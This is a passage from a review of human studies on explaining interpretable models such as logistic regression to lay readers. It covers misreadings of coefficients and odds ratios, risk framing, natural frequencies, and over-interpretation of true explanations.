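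Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about models for public policy in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They tested how well models could be explained to the people who would work with them, and found that models experts call interpretable were not reliably easier to explain than "black boxes", whose workings are hidden. They suggest that more information about a model may confuse people and make them do worse on objective tests.

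People do seem to remember two coefficients, however. In a pilot for the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people for their own estimate before showing them the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two coefficients with earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the prediction than the other participants did. They had apparently learned how much the model adds to the price for a bathroom and begun to use that in their own estimates.

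### What would a change do?

Much of what people know about a model's behaviour is common sense. Most would say that better grades improve an applicant's chances of getting into university, even without reading an explanation of the admissions program. So that people couldn't rely on common sense, *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) hid the names of three features and asked what raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" would do.

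Their program was a linear regression with 15 features that scored applicants for a master's degree. The researchers divided the scores into four bands, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". They analysed data from 199 participants recruited online, about 70% of whom said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. Of the 12 quiz questions, three were about the unnamed features, four asked which of several changes would help an applicant most, and five asked for the program's decision or for the strongest of three applicants.

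Everyone could see which features the program used. Four of the five groups got something more:

| What people could use | Correct answers out of 12 | Own rating of their understanding (1 to 7) | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of features only | 4.6 | 4.7 | |
| Example applicants with their decisions | 5.2 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Bar chart of each feature's contribution | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Page for changing features and seeing the new decision | 6.9 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
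| Bar chart and page for changes | 7.5 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

(Cheng and colleagues write that all four explanations significantly improved the scores, but according to their own table, the small gain from examples alone could be due to chance.)

The bar chart is the closest of these to a short written list of reasons. It stacked the contributions and marked the scores at which the decision would change, and it raised the number of correct answers by 1.3 compared with the bare list of features. Letting people try out changes helped more, but the group that had both still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

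*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) offers a clue to why coefficients are hard to use. The study used charts to explain models of Boston house prices. One version showed a single number to multiply each feature by. Another showed a line graph for each feature, which could be curved, and a third mixed the two. Participants used the charts to answer questions such as how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another.

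People who had only the multipliers made the largest errors, and people who had only line graphs made the smallest. To use a line graph, people read off two heights and subtract, but to use a multiplier, they have to find the size of the change, multiply, and keep track of minus signs. One participant who saw the mixed version complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion of the math".

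People did read multipliers faster than a full set of line graphs, and remembered them better. Abdul and colleagues contradict themselves about which version people found easiest to understand, so the answers to the what-if questions are better evidence.

These participants were also unusually good with charts. The researchers admitted only people who scored at least 80% on a graph-reading test, and 398 of the 1,858 who tried got in. Some of those who failed may have been rushing through an online job, but Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay people aren't well enough prepared to interpret explanations of this kind. They suggest simple text instead, but warn that it might be less accurate.

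Someone explaining a logistic regression could borrow the line graph, as long as it is about one person. Alice's graph would show the feature along the bottom and her predicted risk rising from left to right. She could read off the effect of any change in the feature without multiplying anything or knowing what log-odds are. Bob would need his own graph, but each curve would be simple, with no peaks or dips. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, study how properties such as the number of peaks and dips affect the effort people feel they need to read a graph.

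### Noticing that the model is wrong

The apartment model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw this weakness in the coefficients and invented an apartment to exploit it, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

which is far too much for a one-bedroom apartment of that size.

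People who could see the coefficients noticed the problem less than people who couldn't, even though they could see the price of a bathroom. In the first two experiments, their estimates were closer to the model's inflated figure. The results were less consistent for a milder case, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that the two-feature model overpriced by $541,000.

Visible coefficients didn't help with ordinary apartments either. People with any model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by accepting its predictions. People who saw two coefficients strayed from their model's predictions about as far as people who used the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients.

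The third experiment changed the order of events. Its 1,000 participants first estimated the prices of all 12 apartments on their own, then learned that they could revise their estimates with a model's help. This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who did not.

In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model, with or without visible coefficients. Half got a message in red whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated predictions. With the message, people corrected the model more whether or not they saw the coefficients, and the two groups no longer differed reliably.

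Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. In their view, people busy with the model's numbers overlook what is odd about the apartment, and the message draws their attention back to it. This explanation fits the results, but it is a little surprising that two coefficients and an adjustment would overload anyone, when the same two coefficients made people so good at simulating the model.

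Another explanation, which fits about as well, is that the coefficients persuaded people to accept the high price. "Each bathroom is worth $350,000" gives a reason for that price, and a reader who takes it as a fact about apartments has no cause to object. Before their first experiment, the researchers had considered that people might follow a model more if they understood how it reached its predictions. A warning about the strange layout would undermine the reason the bathroom coefficient gives, and people who had already settled on their own price would be less likely to be persuaded by that reason. If this is what happened, a shorter explanation wouldn't have helped.

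The experiments can't show which account is right, but the researchers' suggestions make sense under either. They would warn people about unusual cases, ask them for their own judgment first, and perhaps hide the coefficients until someone asks to see them.

All these participants were judging apartments they had no personal stake in. An applicant reading about her own loan knows things about her case that aren't in the model, so she may be quicker to see that something is wrong. She may also be less willing to accept a reason for a refusal than a stranger would be to accept a reason for an apartment's price.

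### Feeling that one understands

People's own reports of whether they understand an explanation are a poor guide to whether they do, though asking takes much less work than testing. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people who were shown how the program worked got about one more answer right, but did not feel they understood it any better. The researchers suggest that the chart made the program look complicated, so people underestimated how much they had learned.

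People who were more familiar with computers rated their understanding higher but didn't score better on the quiz. People with a university degree got about one more answer right but rated their understanding no higher than others did. A company that relied on such ratings to choose between two explanations could easily pick the one people understand less well.

Zytek and colleagues had 13 of the social workers in Colorado try out the screen on 73 cases in total. The social workers found the list of contributions helpful in 92% of cases, and a page for changing features and seeing the new score helpful in only 16%. None of them ever found the general ranking of features helpful.

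This is almost the reverse of the quiz results, where trying out changes helped more than a chart of contributions. But the social workers normally have five to ten minutes for a case, and Cheng's participants took at least five minutes longer when they could try out changes. The social workers also wanted evidence about a child, and a list of risk factors resembles the one they would draw up themselves. Such a list may be the best aid to their decision even if they learn less about the model from it.

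Zytek and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood the score, and they couldn't tell whether the decisions were good because the records were partly artificial. When they asked what had made people trust the model more or less, the most common answer was that the score agreed with the social worker's own view. That is a sensible reason to feel reassured, but social workers can compare the score with their own view without having the score explained.

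They also ran the study with 12 data and social scientists who had no experience of child welfare. These participants said they had relied on the score "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for the social workers. One understood so little about a case that they would "completely defer to the model". Expertise in data evidently did not make up for inexperience with families, as we would expect from Chen and colleagues' argument.

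### Prices are easier than probabilities

Of the experiments with coefficients described here, Slack's is the only one that certainly used a logistic regression. The models of apartment prices, university admissions and Boston houses were linear. Researchers often call both kinds "linear models", which makes it tempting to apply results from one kind to the other.

In the apartment study, "Each bathroom is worth $350,000" is true of every apartment the model can price. No equally simple sentence is true of the probabilities from a logistic regression, as the example of Alice and Bob showed. So the good results with two coefficients probably overestimate how well lay people would do with the probabilities from a logistic regression of the same size.

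The admissions study is easier to apply here, because its program compared a total with fixed cut-offs, as a logistic regression does when it is used only for yes-or-no decisions. A similar chart for the sample car would show a reader that the car passed, what counted for and against it, and how close the decision was.

Such a chart could be enough for someone who only wants to know whether she will get a loan, but a patient deciding about a treatment needs the probability itself. Slack's participants calculated probabilities on their worksheets, but they only had to say whether each was above or below 0.5. Nobody asked them what a probability of 15% meant, or how much worse it was than 5%.

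## Can lay people understand odds, probabilities and frequencies?

People who get a risk score or read about a medical study need to know what the numbers mean. In 1999, newspapers misread a figure from a logistic regression about heart patients.

### "40% less likely"

*The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999) examined whether doctors treat chest pain differently depending on the patient's race and sex. Each of 720 primary care doctors watched a randomly chosen video of an actor playing a patient. The actors wore identical gowns and described their symptoms from a script. The doctors also saw some test results, then decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterisation, an examination of the heart using a thin tube. The researchers analysed these decisions with a logistic regression.

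The odds ratio was 0.6 for women compared with men, and also 0.6 for Black patients compared with white patients. USA Today, as quoted in California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, turned this into "40% less likely". But the doctors referred 84.7% of the women and 90.6% of the men, and the percentages for Black and white patients were the same as these. For women and men, the calculation is:

odds for men = 90.6 / 9.4 = 9.6

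odds for women = 84.7 / 15.3 = 5.5

odds ratio = 5.5 / 9.6 = 0.57, or about 0.6

risk ratio = 84.7 / 90.6 = 0.93

The doctors were about 7% less likely to refer a woman than a man. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) gives the same risk ratio and cites a 1999 critique by Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch. The odds ratio and the risk ratio differ so much because the doctors referred about nine in ten patients.

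*Science Journalism and How To Present Probabilities* quotes a small test from the blog Language Log. If doctors referred 90.6% of white men and were 60% as likely to refer women and Black patients, what percentage of these two groups did they refer? Readers who do the arithmetic correctly will answer 54%, which is about 30 points too low. The Philadelphia Inquirer served its readers better by printing the actual percentages, 91% for white men and 85% for women and Black patients.

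The difference was also limited to Black women. When Schulman and colleagues added an interaction between race and sex to their model, white women and Black men had the same odds of a referral as white men, while the odds ratio for Black women was 0.4. The published figures imply that doctors referred about 79% of Black women and 91% of everyone else. A trade article, *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), reported that Black women received "just 40% of the referrals of white men", which would mean a referral rate of 36%.

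The White House had already held meetings about the result when the journal printed criticism of it in July. Three doctors restated the result as counts of patients. Out of ten patients in each group, the doctors in the study would have referred nine white men, nine Black men, nine white women and eight Black women. According to California Healthline, Schulman's team conceded that the odds ratios had probably caused confusion, and the journal's editors accepted responsibility for the media's overinterpretation.

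A correct risk ratio can also give a one-sided impression. Doctors were 13% less likely to refer a Black woman than another patient, which may sound minor. But about 21% of Black women were not referred, compared with 9% of the other patients, so Black women were more than twice as likely to go without a referral. Both comparisons are true, and readers can work out either one if the report gives the referral rates, 79% for Black women and 91% for the others.

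### How often do trained readers get it wrong?

Researchers also make the journalists' mistake of interpreting odds ratios as risk ratios. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites a review of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology, 26% of which did this. A later review of obesity research found a similar share, 23.2%.

Researchers who publish in the leading medical journals seem to be more careful. Knol and colleagues checked 288 randomised trials that five of these journals published in 2008. In 24 of them, the researchers gave an odds ratio for the main outcome. None explicitly treated it as a risk ratio, but none warned readers against doing so. One trial in the sample compared two ways of labelling a drug's strength. Eleven of 14 doctors made a dosing error with one label, and three of 14 did with the other. Errors were 3.7 times as likely with the worse label, but the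 odds ratio in the article was 13.4.

*Understanding of Statistical Terms Routinely Used in Meta-Analyses* (Mavros, Alexiou and colleagues, 2013) tested 315 researchers who had published biomedical articles. One question compared how well two drugs cured an infection. The odds ratio for the new drug was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 0.41 to 0.91. Only 51% correctly answered that the new drug was less effective. To get this right, they only had to know that an odds ratio below 1 means fewer cures, not how odds differ from probability.

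A question about a risk ratio had a higher success rate, 71%, but this doesn't show that risk ratios are easier to understand, because the question was different and its official answer is doubtful. The risk ratio for kidney damage was 1.05, with a confidence interval of 0.51 to 2.19, and participants were supposed to say that the two drugs were equally harmful. With an interval that wide, the new drug could halve the risk or double it. Mavros and colleagues counted "I am not sure" as wrong, but it was arguably the best answer.

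Switching to risk ratios wouldn't remove the difficulty. *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development* describes a group in which 32 of 64 people interpreted a risk ratio correctly and only 16 of 65 could calculate one.

None of these studies tested lay readers, who are unlikely to do better than published researchers. Careful wording may not prevent the mistake either. *Converting an odds ratio to a range of plausible relative risks* argues that phrases like "a 20% reduction in the odds" don't help most people, because they misunderstand odds themselves. The same objection applies to "One more unit multiplies your odds by five", even though that sentence is exactly true of the model.

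### Half the risk, or 99% instead of 98%

Describing a change in risk is difficult even without odds. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take medication for ten years. Of those told that it would reduce their risk of dying from cardiovascular disease by 50%, 68% (90 of 132) said they would take it. Of those told that it would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% (25 of 136) said they would.

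Both questions describe a drop in risk from 2% to 1%. One version gave a *relative* change in a bad outcome and the other gave two *absolute* probabilities of a good one, so we can't tell why the answers differed. The doctors who saw "50%" never learned the starting risk. For all they knew, the medication would reduce it from 40% to 20%, so saying yes wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Researchers in Geneva tested several ways of presenting a drug's benefit, according to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011). They sent questionnaires about an invented drug trial to all 1,431 doctors in the city and to 1,121 people who had recently been in hospital, and 56% of the doctors and 65% of the patients replied. Some respondents read that 96% of patients survived with the new drug and 94% with the old one. Others read that 4% died with the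 new drug and 6% with the old one, or that the new drug reduced deaths by a third.

The format affected doctors about as much as patients. People made the most accurate decisions when they received the survival rates, death rates and relative reduction together. *Communicating health risks can be tricky* (O'Reilly, 2011) reported on a Cochrane review of 35 studies, which likewise found that both patients and doctors struggle with health probabilities.

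For a logistic regression, this suggests giving the probability before and after a change, and adding a comparison only if there is room. The two women from Molnar's cervical cancer model have predicted risks of about 5% and 15%. The second woman's odds are 3.2 times as high as the first's. Her risk is 2.9 times as high, or ten percentage points higher, and her chance of not having cancer is 85% instead of 95%. People can estimate all these comparisons from the two risks, but they can't work out either risk from "2.9 times" alone.

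### Counting people instead of using percentages

The experiments on relative and absolute risk concern a difference between two probabilities, but a logistic regression also produces a single probability for each case. A popular suggestion is to express this probability as a count of people or things. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recommends this in *Reckoning with Risk*, and Maruf and colleagues followed his advice when they wrote "85 out of 100 cars" instead of "85%". They always counted out of 100 because people may misjudge proportions when the totals vary. For example, nine out of 100 can seem like more than one out of ten.

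Gigerenzer's *natural frequencies* are also meant to help people combine several numbers. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared them with odds. In the study, 167 medical students and 162 psychology students each worked through a problem about a virus test in both formats.

In the frequency version, 10 out of 1,000 people have the virus. Eight of these 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 people without the virus. Altogether 103 people test positive, and 8 of them are infected. In the odds version, the odds of infection start at 10 to 990. A positive test multiplies them by eight, which makes them 80 to 990.

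The students also had to say how many of the people who test positive twice are infected. With odds, one multiplies by eight again and gets 640 to 990. With frequencies, one has to work out that about 6 of the 8 infected people and 9 of the 95 others would test positive again, which gives 6 out of 15.

| Correct answers | Frequencies | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| After one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
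| After two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Frequencies probably worked better for one test because the counts already reflect how rare the virus is, so the students only had to add 8 and 95. For two tests, they had to turn the counts back into percentages and multiply. Only 12 of the 119 students who solved the one-test problem with frequencies also solved the two-test problem, compared with 29 of 71 with odds. The students still found the frequencies easier to understand.

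A logistic regression resembles a series of tests because each feature multiplies the odds by some factor. Odds would therefore be the better format for working through all of a model's features. But if only about a tenth of students can manage two steps, very few lay readers would manage six steps.

The wrong answers also suggest that some students confused odds with probabilities. The most common kind of mistake with odds after one test, made by 43 students, was to get the 80 right but the second number wrong, such as by writing "80 to 920". Multiplying a probability of 10 in 1,000 by eight leads to this answer, since it gives 80 in 1,000 and leaves 920. The questionnaire, in English translation, described the "chance" of infection as increasing eightfold, which may have encouraged the mistake. The students also thought the same test was more accurate when it was described in odds, perhaps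 because "eightfold" sounds impressive.

Frequencies don't reliably prevent mistakes either. Schulz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 76% of people got the one-test problem wrong even with frequencies. In their own study, the advantage of frequencies for one test was smaller among students who hadn't seen such problems before, and among psychology students it could have been due to chance. Students who had seen such problems did especially well with frequencies but worse than the others with odds. The students' results seem to depend on which method they had practised, and most lay readers have practised neither.

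This kind of experiment doesn't show that "15 out of 100" is clearer than "15%" when the reader doesn't have to combine the number with others. The two then contain the same information, and neither saves the reader any arithmetic. The advantage of a count is that the writer has to say what the 100 are. "Fifteen out of 100 women like you have this cancer" is a statement about real women, so it can be false even if the model does output 15%, whereas "The model gives you a 15% risk" only describes the model's output. A writer who turns a percentage into a count to make it friendlier may therefore change its meaning.

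### Three percentages for one car

The sample car that Maruf and colleagues use as their example shows how much can depend on what the writer counts. Someone who asked how sure the model was that this car is acceptable could truthfully hear any of three figures:

| Figure | What it describes | What a reader could mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | The model's probability that this car is acceptable | The share of acceptable cars among similar cars in the original dataset |
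| 85 out of 100 | The share of training cars with four seats and medium safety that the model accepts | The chance that this car is acceptable |
| 95.67% | The share of the 208 test cars that the model classed correctly | The chance that the model is right about this car |

Participants in the car study saw only "85 out of 100", as part of the unifying explanation. This is the number of cars in a group that the model accepts, though it can easily be mistaken for the model's confidence in the sample car. A car with a probability of 51% and a car with a probability of 99% each add one to the count. If the model gave every car in a group a probability of 65%, it would accept 100 out of 100.

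The count also doesn't depend on whether the decisions were correct. If a bad model accepted every car with four seats and medium safety, the explanation would be "all 100 cars are deemed acceptable by the AI system", which would sound even more reassuring.

Of the three figures, only the 65% uses all the model's information about this particular car. But the model was fitted to equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable cars, and correcting for the discarded ones lowers the figure to about 45%. The 45% is the better figure for a dealer whose stock resembles the original dataset, and the 65% is better if about half of the dealer's cars are acceptable.

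The discarded cars affect the 85 as well. The table of coefficients allows 192 different cars with four seats and medium safety, and the model accepts about 135 of them, or 70 out of 100. The share is higher among the training cars because many of the cars the model would have rejected were discarded. With the corrected intercept, the model would accept slightly fewer than half of the 192.

The 95.67% accuracy is an average over easy and difficult cars. The model is very unlikely to be wrong about the worst car in the table, but the sample car is much closer to the threshold. If the model's probability of 65% is right, its decision to accept the sample car has a 35% chance of being wrong, even though the model is wrong about fewer than 5% of the test cars.

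The model's accuracy also depends on the mix of cars. The test had 106 acceptable and 102 unacceptable cars, whereas 70% of the cars in the original dataset were unacceptable. The model made nine mistakes in the test. With the original mix, its accuracy would be about 93.8% if all nine were unacceptable cars that it accepted, and about 97.5% if all nine were acceptable cars that it rejected. A given accuracy is also less impressive when one answer is much more common: rejecting every car would be right 49% of the time in the test but 70% of the time in the original dataset.

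Maruf and colleagues left accuracy out of their explanations and list this as a limitation, since people need to know when they can trust a prediction. Zukerman and Maruf address this in a separate paper, *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (2024).

One could write, "The model gives this car a 65% chance of being acceptable. In a test on 208 other cars, it classed 199 correctly." Both sentences are sound and make clear what their numbers refer to. A reader who also wants to know how the boot affected the car's chance needs a second probability, such as "With a small boot, the model would give it 39%." Correcting for the discarded cars would change the two probabilities to 45% and 22%.

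The 199 correct answers show that the model usually puts cars on the right side of the threshold, but a reader could still mistake them for proof that the 65% is trustworthy. The model could get that many right even if its probabilities were too high or too low. To check the 65%, one would have to count how many of the test cars with probabilities near 65% were acceptable. With only 208 test cars, there may be too few of these for a reliable answer.

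## What people wrongly infer from a true explanation

*Over-interpretation* means drawing a conclusion from a true explanation that doesn't support it. For example, a reader over-interprets a true sentence if she takes 199 correct classifications out of 208 as proof that the car model's 65% is accurate. Checking the sentence against the formula wouldn't reveal her mistake, because the mistake is in the conclusion she added.

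Suppose she reads that seating capacity matters more to the car model than any other feature. This is true in the sense that changing the seating capacity can move the log-odds by up to 4.24, compared with 4.22 for safety and less for every other feature. She may well conclude that more seats always improve a car's chances, but a car with more than four seats (coefficient 1.28) does slightly worse than the same car with four (1.48).

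An unsupported conclusion can also be true by luck. If she had concluded only that four seats are better than two, she would have been right, but nothing in the sentence supported that conclusion.

### A quiz in which "cannot infer" is an answer

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people do this. They recruited 200 people in the UK through an online platform, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. They randomly assigned 101 people to get explanations of a logistic regression and 99 to get explanations of a decision tree. Both models predicted whether a person was at high or low risk of a disease. The logistic regression used seven features, including blood glucose, insulin and body mass index (BMI), and the decision tree used only three of these.

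Each participant saw four explanations:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map for one patient, showing which combinations of two features would lead to a high-risk or low-risk result (a *decision surface*)
- a counterfactual statement with the smallest change to two features that would reverse one patient's result
- the model itself, which for the logistic regression meant its equation and a table of coefficients

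To stop people from combining what they learned, the researchers presented each explanation as belonging to a different model for a different disease.

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements, so the correct answer for the other was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement | Correct on the open statement, logistic regression only |
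|---|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% | about 27% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual statement | 53% | 39% | about 39% |
| Equation or tree | 50% | about 27% | about 33% |

(The approximate figures follow from the coefficients in the researchers' statistical analysis.)

Xuan and colleagues made the logistic regression's importance chart by taking the size of each coefficient, ignoring its sign, and scaling the bars to add up to 1. Coefficients of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 would become bars of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. People were then asked whether increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart shows how much each factor matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk, yet about three-quarters of the people who saw the logistic regression's chart thought they could tell from it. Most of them presumably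 answered "true", since many people know that a high BMI goes with diabetes.

For the map and the counterfactual statement, the open statement was that BMI and glucose influenced that patient's result more than the other five features did. Both explanations were about BMI and glucose, but neither compared them with the other features.

People also had trouble with inferences that the counterfactual statement did support. Participants in the decision tree group read that a patient would have been low-risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. Some then had to judge whether a BMI of 29 would have been enough without the change in glucose. They had read in a note that changing both was the smallest possible change, so the BMI alone wouldn't have been enough. A reader has to notice the word "smallest" and work out what it implies, and only about half of the participants got such statements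 right. They also rated counterfactual statements the least detailed of the four explanations.

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their confidence averaged 72 for settled statements and 67 for open ones. On settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. On open statements, people who correctly answered "cannot infer" were less confident than those who chose "true" or "false". This difference was clear for the importance chart and for the equation or tree, but for the other two explanations it could be due to chance.

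### How much of this comes from the quiz?

Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33% on every statement. Most scores on the open statements are below that, so people preferred "true" or "false" to "cannot infer". Someone who tossed a coin between "true" and "false" would get 0% on the open statements and 50% on the settled ones. The scores of 50% for the equation or tree and 53% for the counterfactual statement are hardly better than that 50%.

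"Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements, but people chose it only 1.9 times on average. The scores in the table imply that they chose it for about 28% of the open statements and 19% of the settled ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. About half of the wrong answers on settled statements were "cannot infer", so people often failed to draw conclusions that an explanation supported.

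It is debatable whether "cannot infer" was a fair option, because people taking a quiz expect the questions to have answers. A participant who already knew that a high BMI goes with diabetes could have answered "true" from general knowledge, ignoring the instruction to rely on the explanation without misreading the explanation itself. The confidence ratings are ambiguous for a similar reason. Xuan and colleagues call the people who missed the limits of an explanation overconfident, but some of those who chose "cannot infer" may have meant "I'm not sure" and reported low confidence for that reason.

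The people in Xuan's study who saw the logistic regression's equation had to judge whether increasing a person's blood pressure and BMI would decrease the predicted risk. The study counted this statement as open, but BMI had a positive coefficient, so a large rise in BMI with a tiny rise in blood pressure would increase the risk, whatever the coefficient for blood pressure. We counted general claims with exceptions like this as false when we judged sentences about the car model. "False" was therefore a reasonable answer here too, and the 33% for the equation is probably too low.

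The importance chart may also have been unsound. Xuan and colleagues describe all their explanations as perfectly faithful, but coefficients reflect importance fairly only if the features are on a common scale. Glucose levels in the study run to 150 and more, so the coefficient for a single unit of glucose would normally be small. Glucose still came out as the most important feature, so the researchers probably rescaled the features first, though they don't mention it. If they didn't, the ranking was misleading, and the participants who "understood" the chart learned something false.

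The four explanations also came in different formats, and most had their own pair of statements. Xuan and colleagues did this deliberately, to show each explanation in its usual form. But it makes it hard to test their main conclusion, that explanations which are easier to understand are also easier to misread. That conclusion rests on a comparison of only four explanations.

The fairest comparison is between the map and the counterfactual statement, because participants judged the same open statement for both. About 24% correctly answered "cannot infer" for the map and 39% for the counterfactual statement, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The map was also much easier to read. These results support the researchers' conclusion, although the picture itself may have made people think they were seeing more of the model than they were.

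The results for individual people give less support to the idea that understanding an explanation leads people to misread it. If it did, those who did best on the settled statements should have done worst on the open ones. Xuan and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the two scores, and people with more education did better on both. The problem seems to be that some explanations leave more gaps that people are tempted to fill, not that understanding is harmful.

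### Why people fill the gaps

One likely reason is that in ordinary conversation, listeners expect a helpful speaker to mention what matters most. If a friend's only comment on a restaurant is that the parking was good, people conclude that the food wasn't. The philosopher Paul Grice called something that a speaker suggests without stating it a *conversational implicature*. Likewise, if people hear an explanation that includes only two of seven features, they will take these to be the two most important.

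This inference would be sensible if a helpful speaker had chosen the features, but Xuan and colleagues picked the two for the map at random from those the model used. (Glucose was the most important feature overall in one of their charts, so some participants may have reached a true conclusion without good grounds.) The statement "With a small boot, the model would class the car as unacceptable" has the same problem. A reader may think the boot was the main reason the sample car passed, although the car's four seats counted for much more, compared with the average car.

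Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people understand the behaviour of machines much as they understand that of other people, by imagining someone who sees a situation in a certain way and acts on it. If an explanation leaves out part of that story, people fill it in with what they would have thought themselves. In one of their examples, software classes a cat in a photo as a carnivore, and the explanation is that it detected whiskers. People will assume that it detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers.

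Jacovi and colleagues didn't test their theory in an experiment, but it fits the people in Kulesza's study who assumed that a music program considered the lyrics. It also fits the BMI example. A doctor who called BMI important would mean that a high BMI is dangerous, and a reader who imagines the model as a doctor will assume the same. But a logistic regression only has a coefficient for BMI, which could be negative.

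On their view, an explanation succeeds if the reader never sees the system do anything that contradicts what she came to believe. Accuracy helps but isn't necessary. This standard has the advantage of covering the reader's own conclusions, but it works better for people who see many predictions than for people who see one. A social worker who wrongly believed that a feature always raises the risk score would eventually see a case that didn't fit, but a loan applicant with a single refusal letter might never find out that she had misunderstood it.

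People also tend to take statements about a model as statements about causes. A patient who learns that the model would have rated her low-risk with a BMI of 29 and a glucose level of 150 may take this as medical advice, although it only describes the model's output. As with the number of Alice's loan applications, a change that lowers the predicted risk may not lower the actual risk.

### Thinking that one understands

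People may also stop looking for gaps because they think they already understand. Psychologists call this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In the original experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated how well they understood everyday devices and natural phenomena, then lowered their ratings after having to explain them or answer questions about them.

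In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people reading explanations of a model that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. They studied 40 people in supervised video calls and 107 people online. The model was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, not a logistic regression.

Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications with the predicted risk for each. Red cells marked facts that raised the risk, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. Participants could point at a cell to see by how much. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's risk by 7 percentage points from the baseline of 32%. Participants could also load more applications, or invent one and see its prediction.

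After exploring the table, they wrote down how the model worked and then answered eight questions about its predictions. At the end, they saw the correct answers. They rated their own understanding at each stage, from 1 to 7:

| When people rated their understanding | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
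| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group got an average of 2.85 questions right and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have given about 1.9. After seeing the correct answers, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

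The questions were hard, since most of them asked which of five ranges a borrower's predicted risk fell in. A low score may have discouraged people who had correctly learned which facts mattered. The explanations also weren't responsible for most of the illusion, because the online group had already rated their understanding at 4.33 without them, and the explanations added only 0.42.

Supervised participants gave lower ratings as soon as they had to write down how the model worked, but the online group's ratings hardly changed until they saw their results. The supervised group spent almost 10 minutes exploring the table, while the online group spent less than 4. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to yourself exposes gaps in your understanding only if you make an effort. A person who just glances at a letter from a bank probably won't notice those gaps.

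Six participants thought aloud as they worked. They found it hard to judge whether something they had noticed about one borrower was true of others. Some also assumed that a feature's effect always goes in one direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

Some of these generalisations would be correct for a logistic regression without interactions, because one more unit of a numerical feature changes everyone's log-odds by the same amount. But Chromik's participants saw percentage points, which would mislead them even about a logistic regression, as the example of Alice and Bob showed.

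Researchers still disagree about what causes the illusion. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* mentions the idea that people mistake access to knowledge for having it, such as when they can look something up on a phone. Someone looking at a table of coefficients might make the same mistake.

### Closing the gaps

The most direct remedy is to state what an explanation doesn't show. Xuan and colleagues attribute this suggestion to van Berkel and colleagues but doubt that it would be enough. An explanation leaves too much open for anyone to list it all, and it isn't clear that people would understand the warnings or apply them correctly.

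With a logistic regression, it is often easier to add missing information than to warn readers that it is missing. Every coefficient has a sign, so the importance chart could use one colour for features that raise the risk and another for features that lower it, instead of carrying a warning such as "This chart doesn't show whether a high BMI raises or lowers the risk." A writer could also add, "A higher BMI raises the predicted risk." If the coefficient is positive and the model has no interactions, this is true of every patient, and it answers the question that most people got wrong.

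The same approach works for conclusions that readers draw from which features an explanation mentions. Readers naturally assume that these are the features that matter most. A writer can make that assumption true by choosing the features that do matter most, or correct it in the same sentence: "With a small boot, the model would reject this car, but its four seats counted for more in its favour than its boot did, compared with an average car." The longer sentence is clumsier, and it would take an experiment to find out whether it prevents the mistake.

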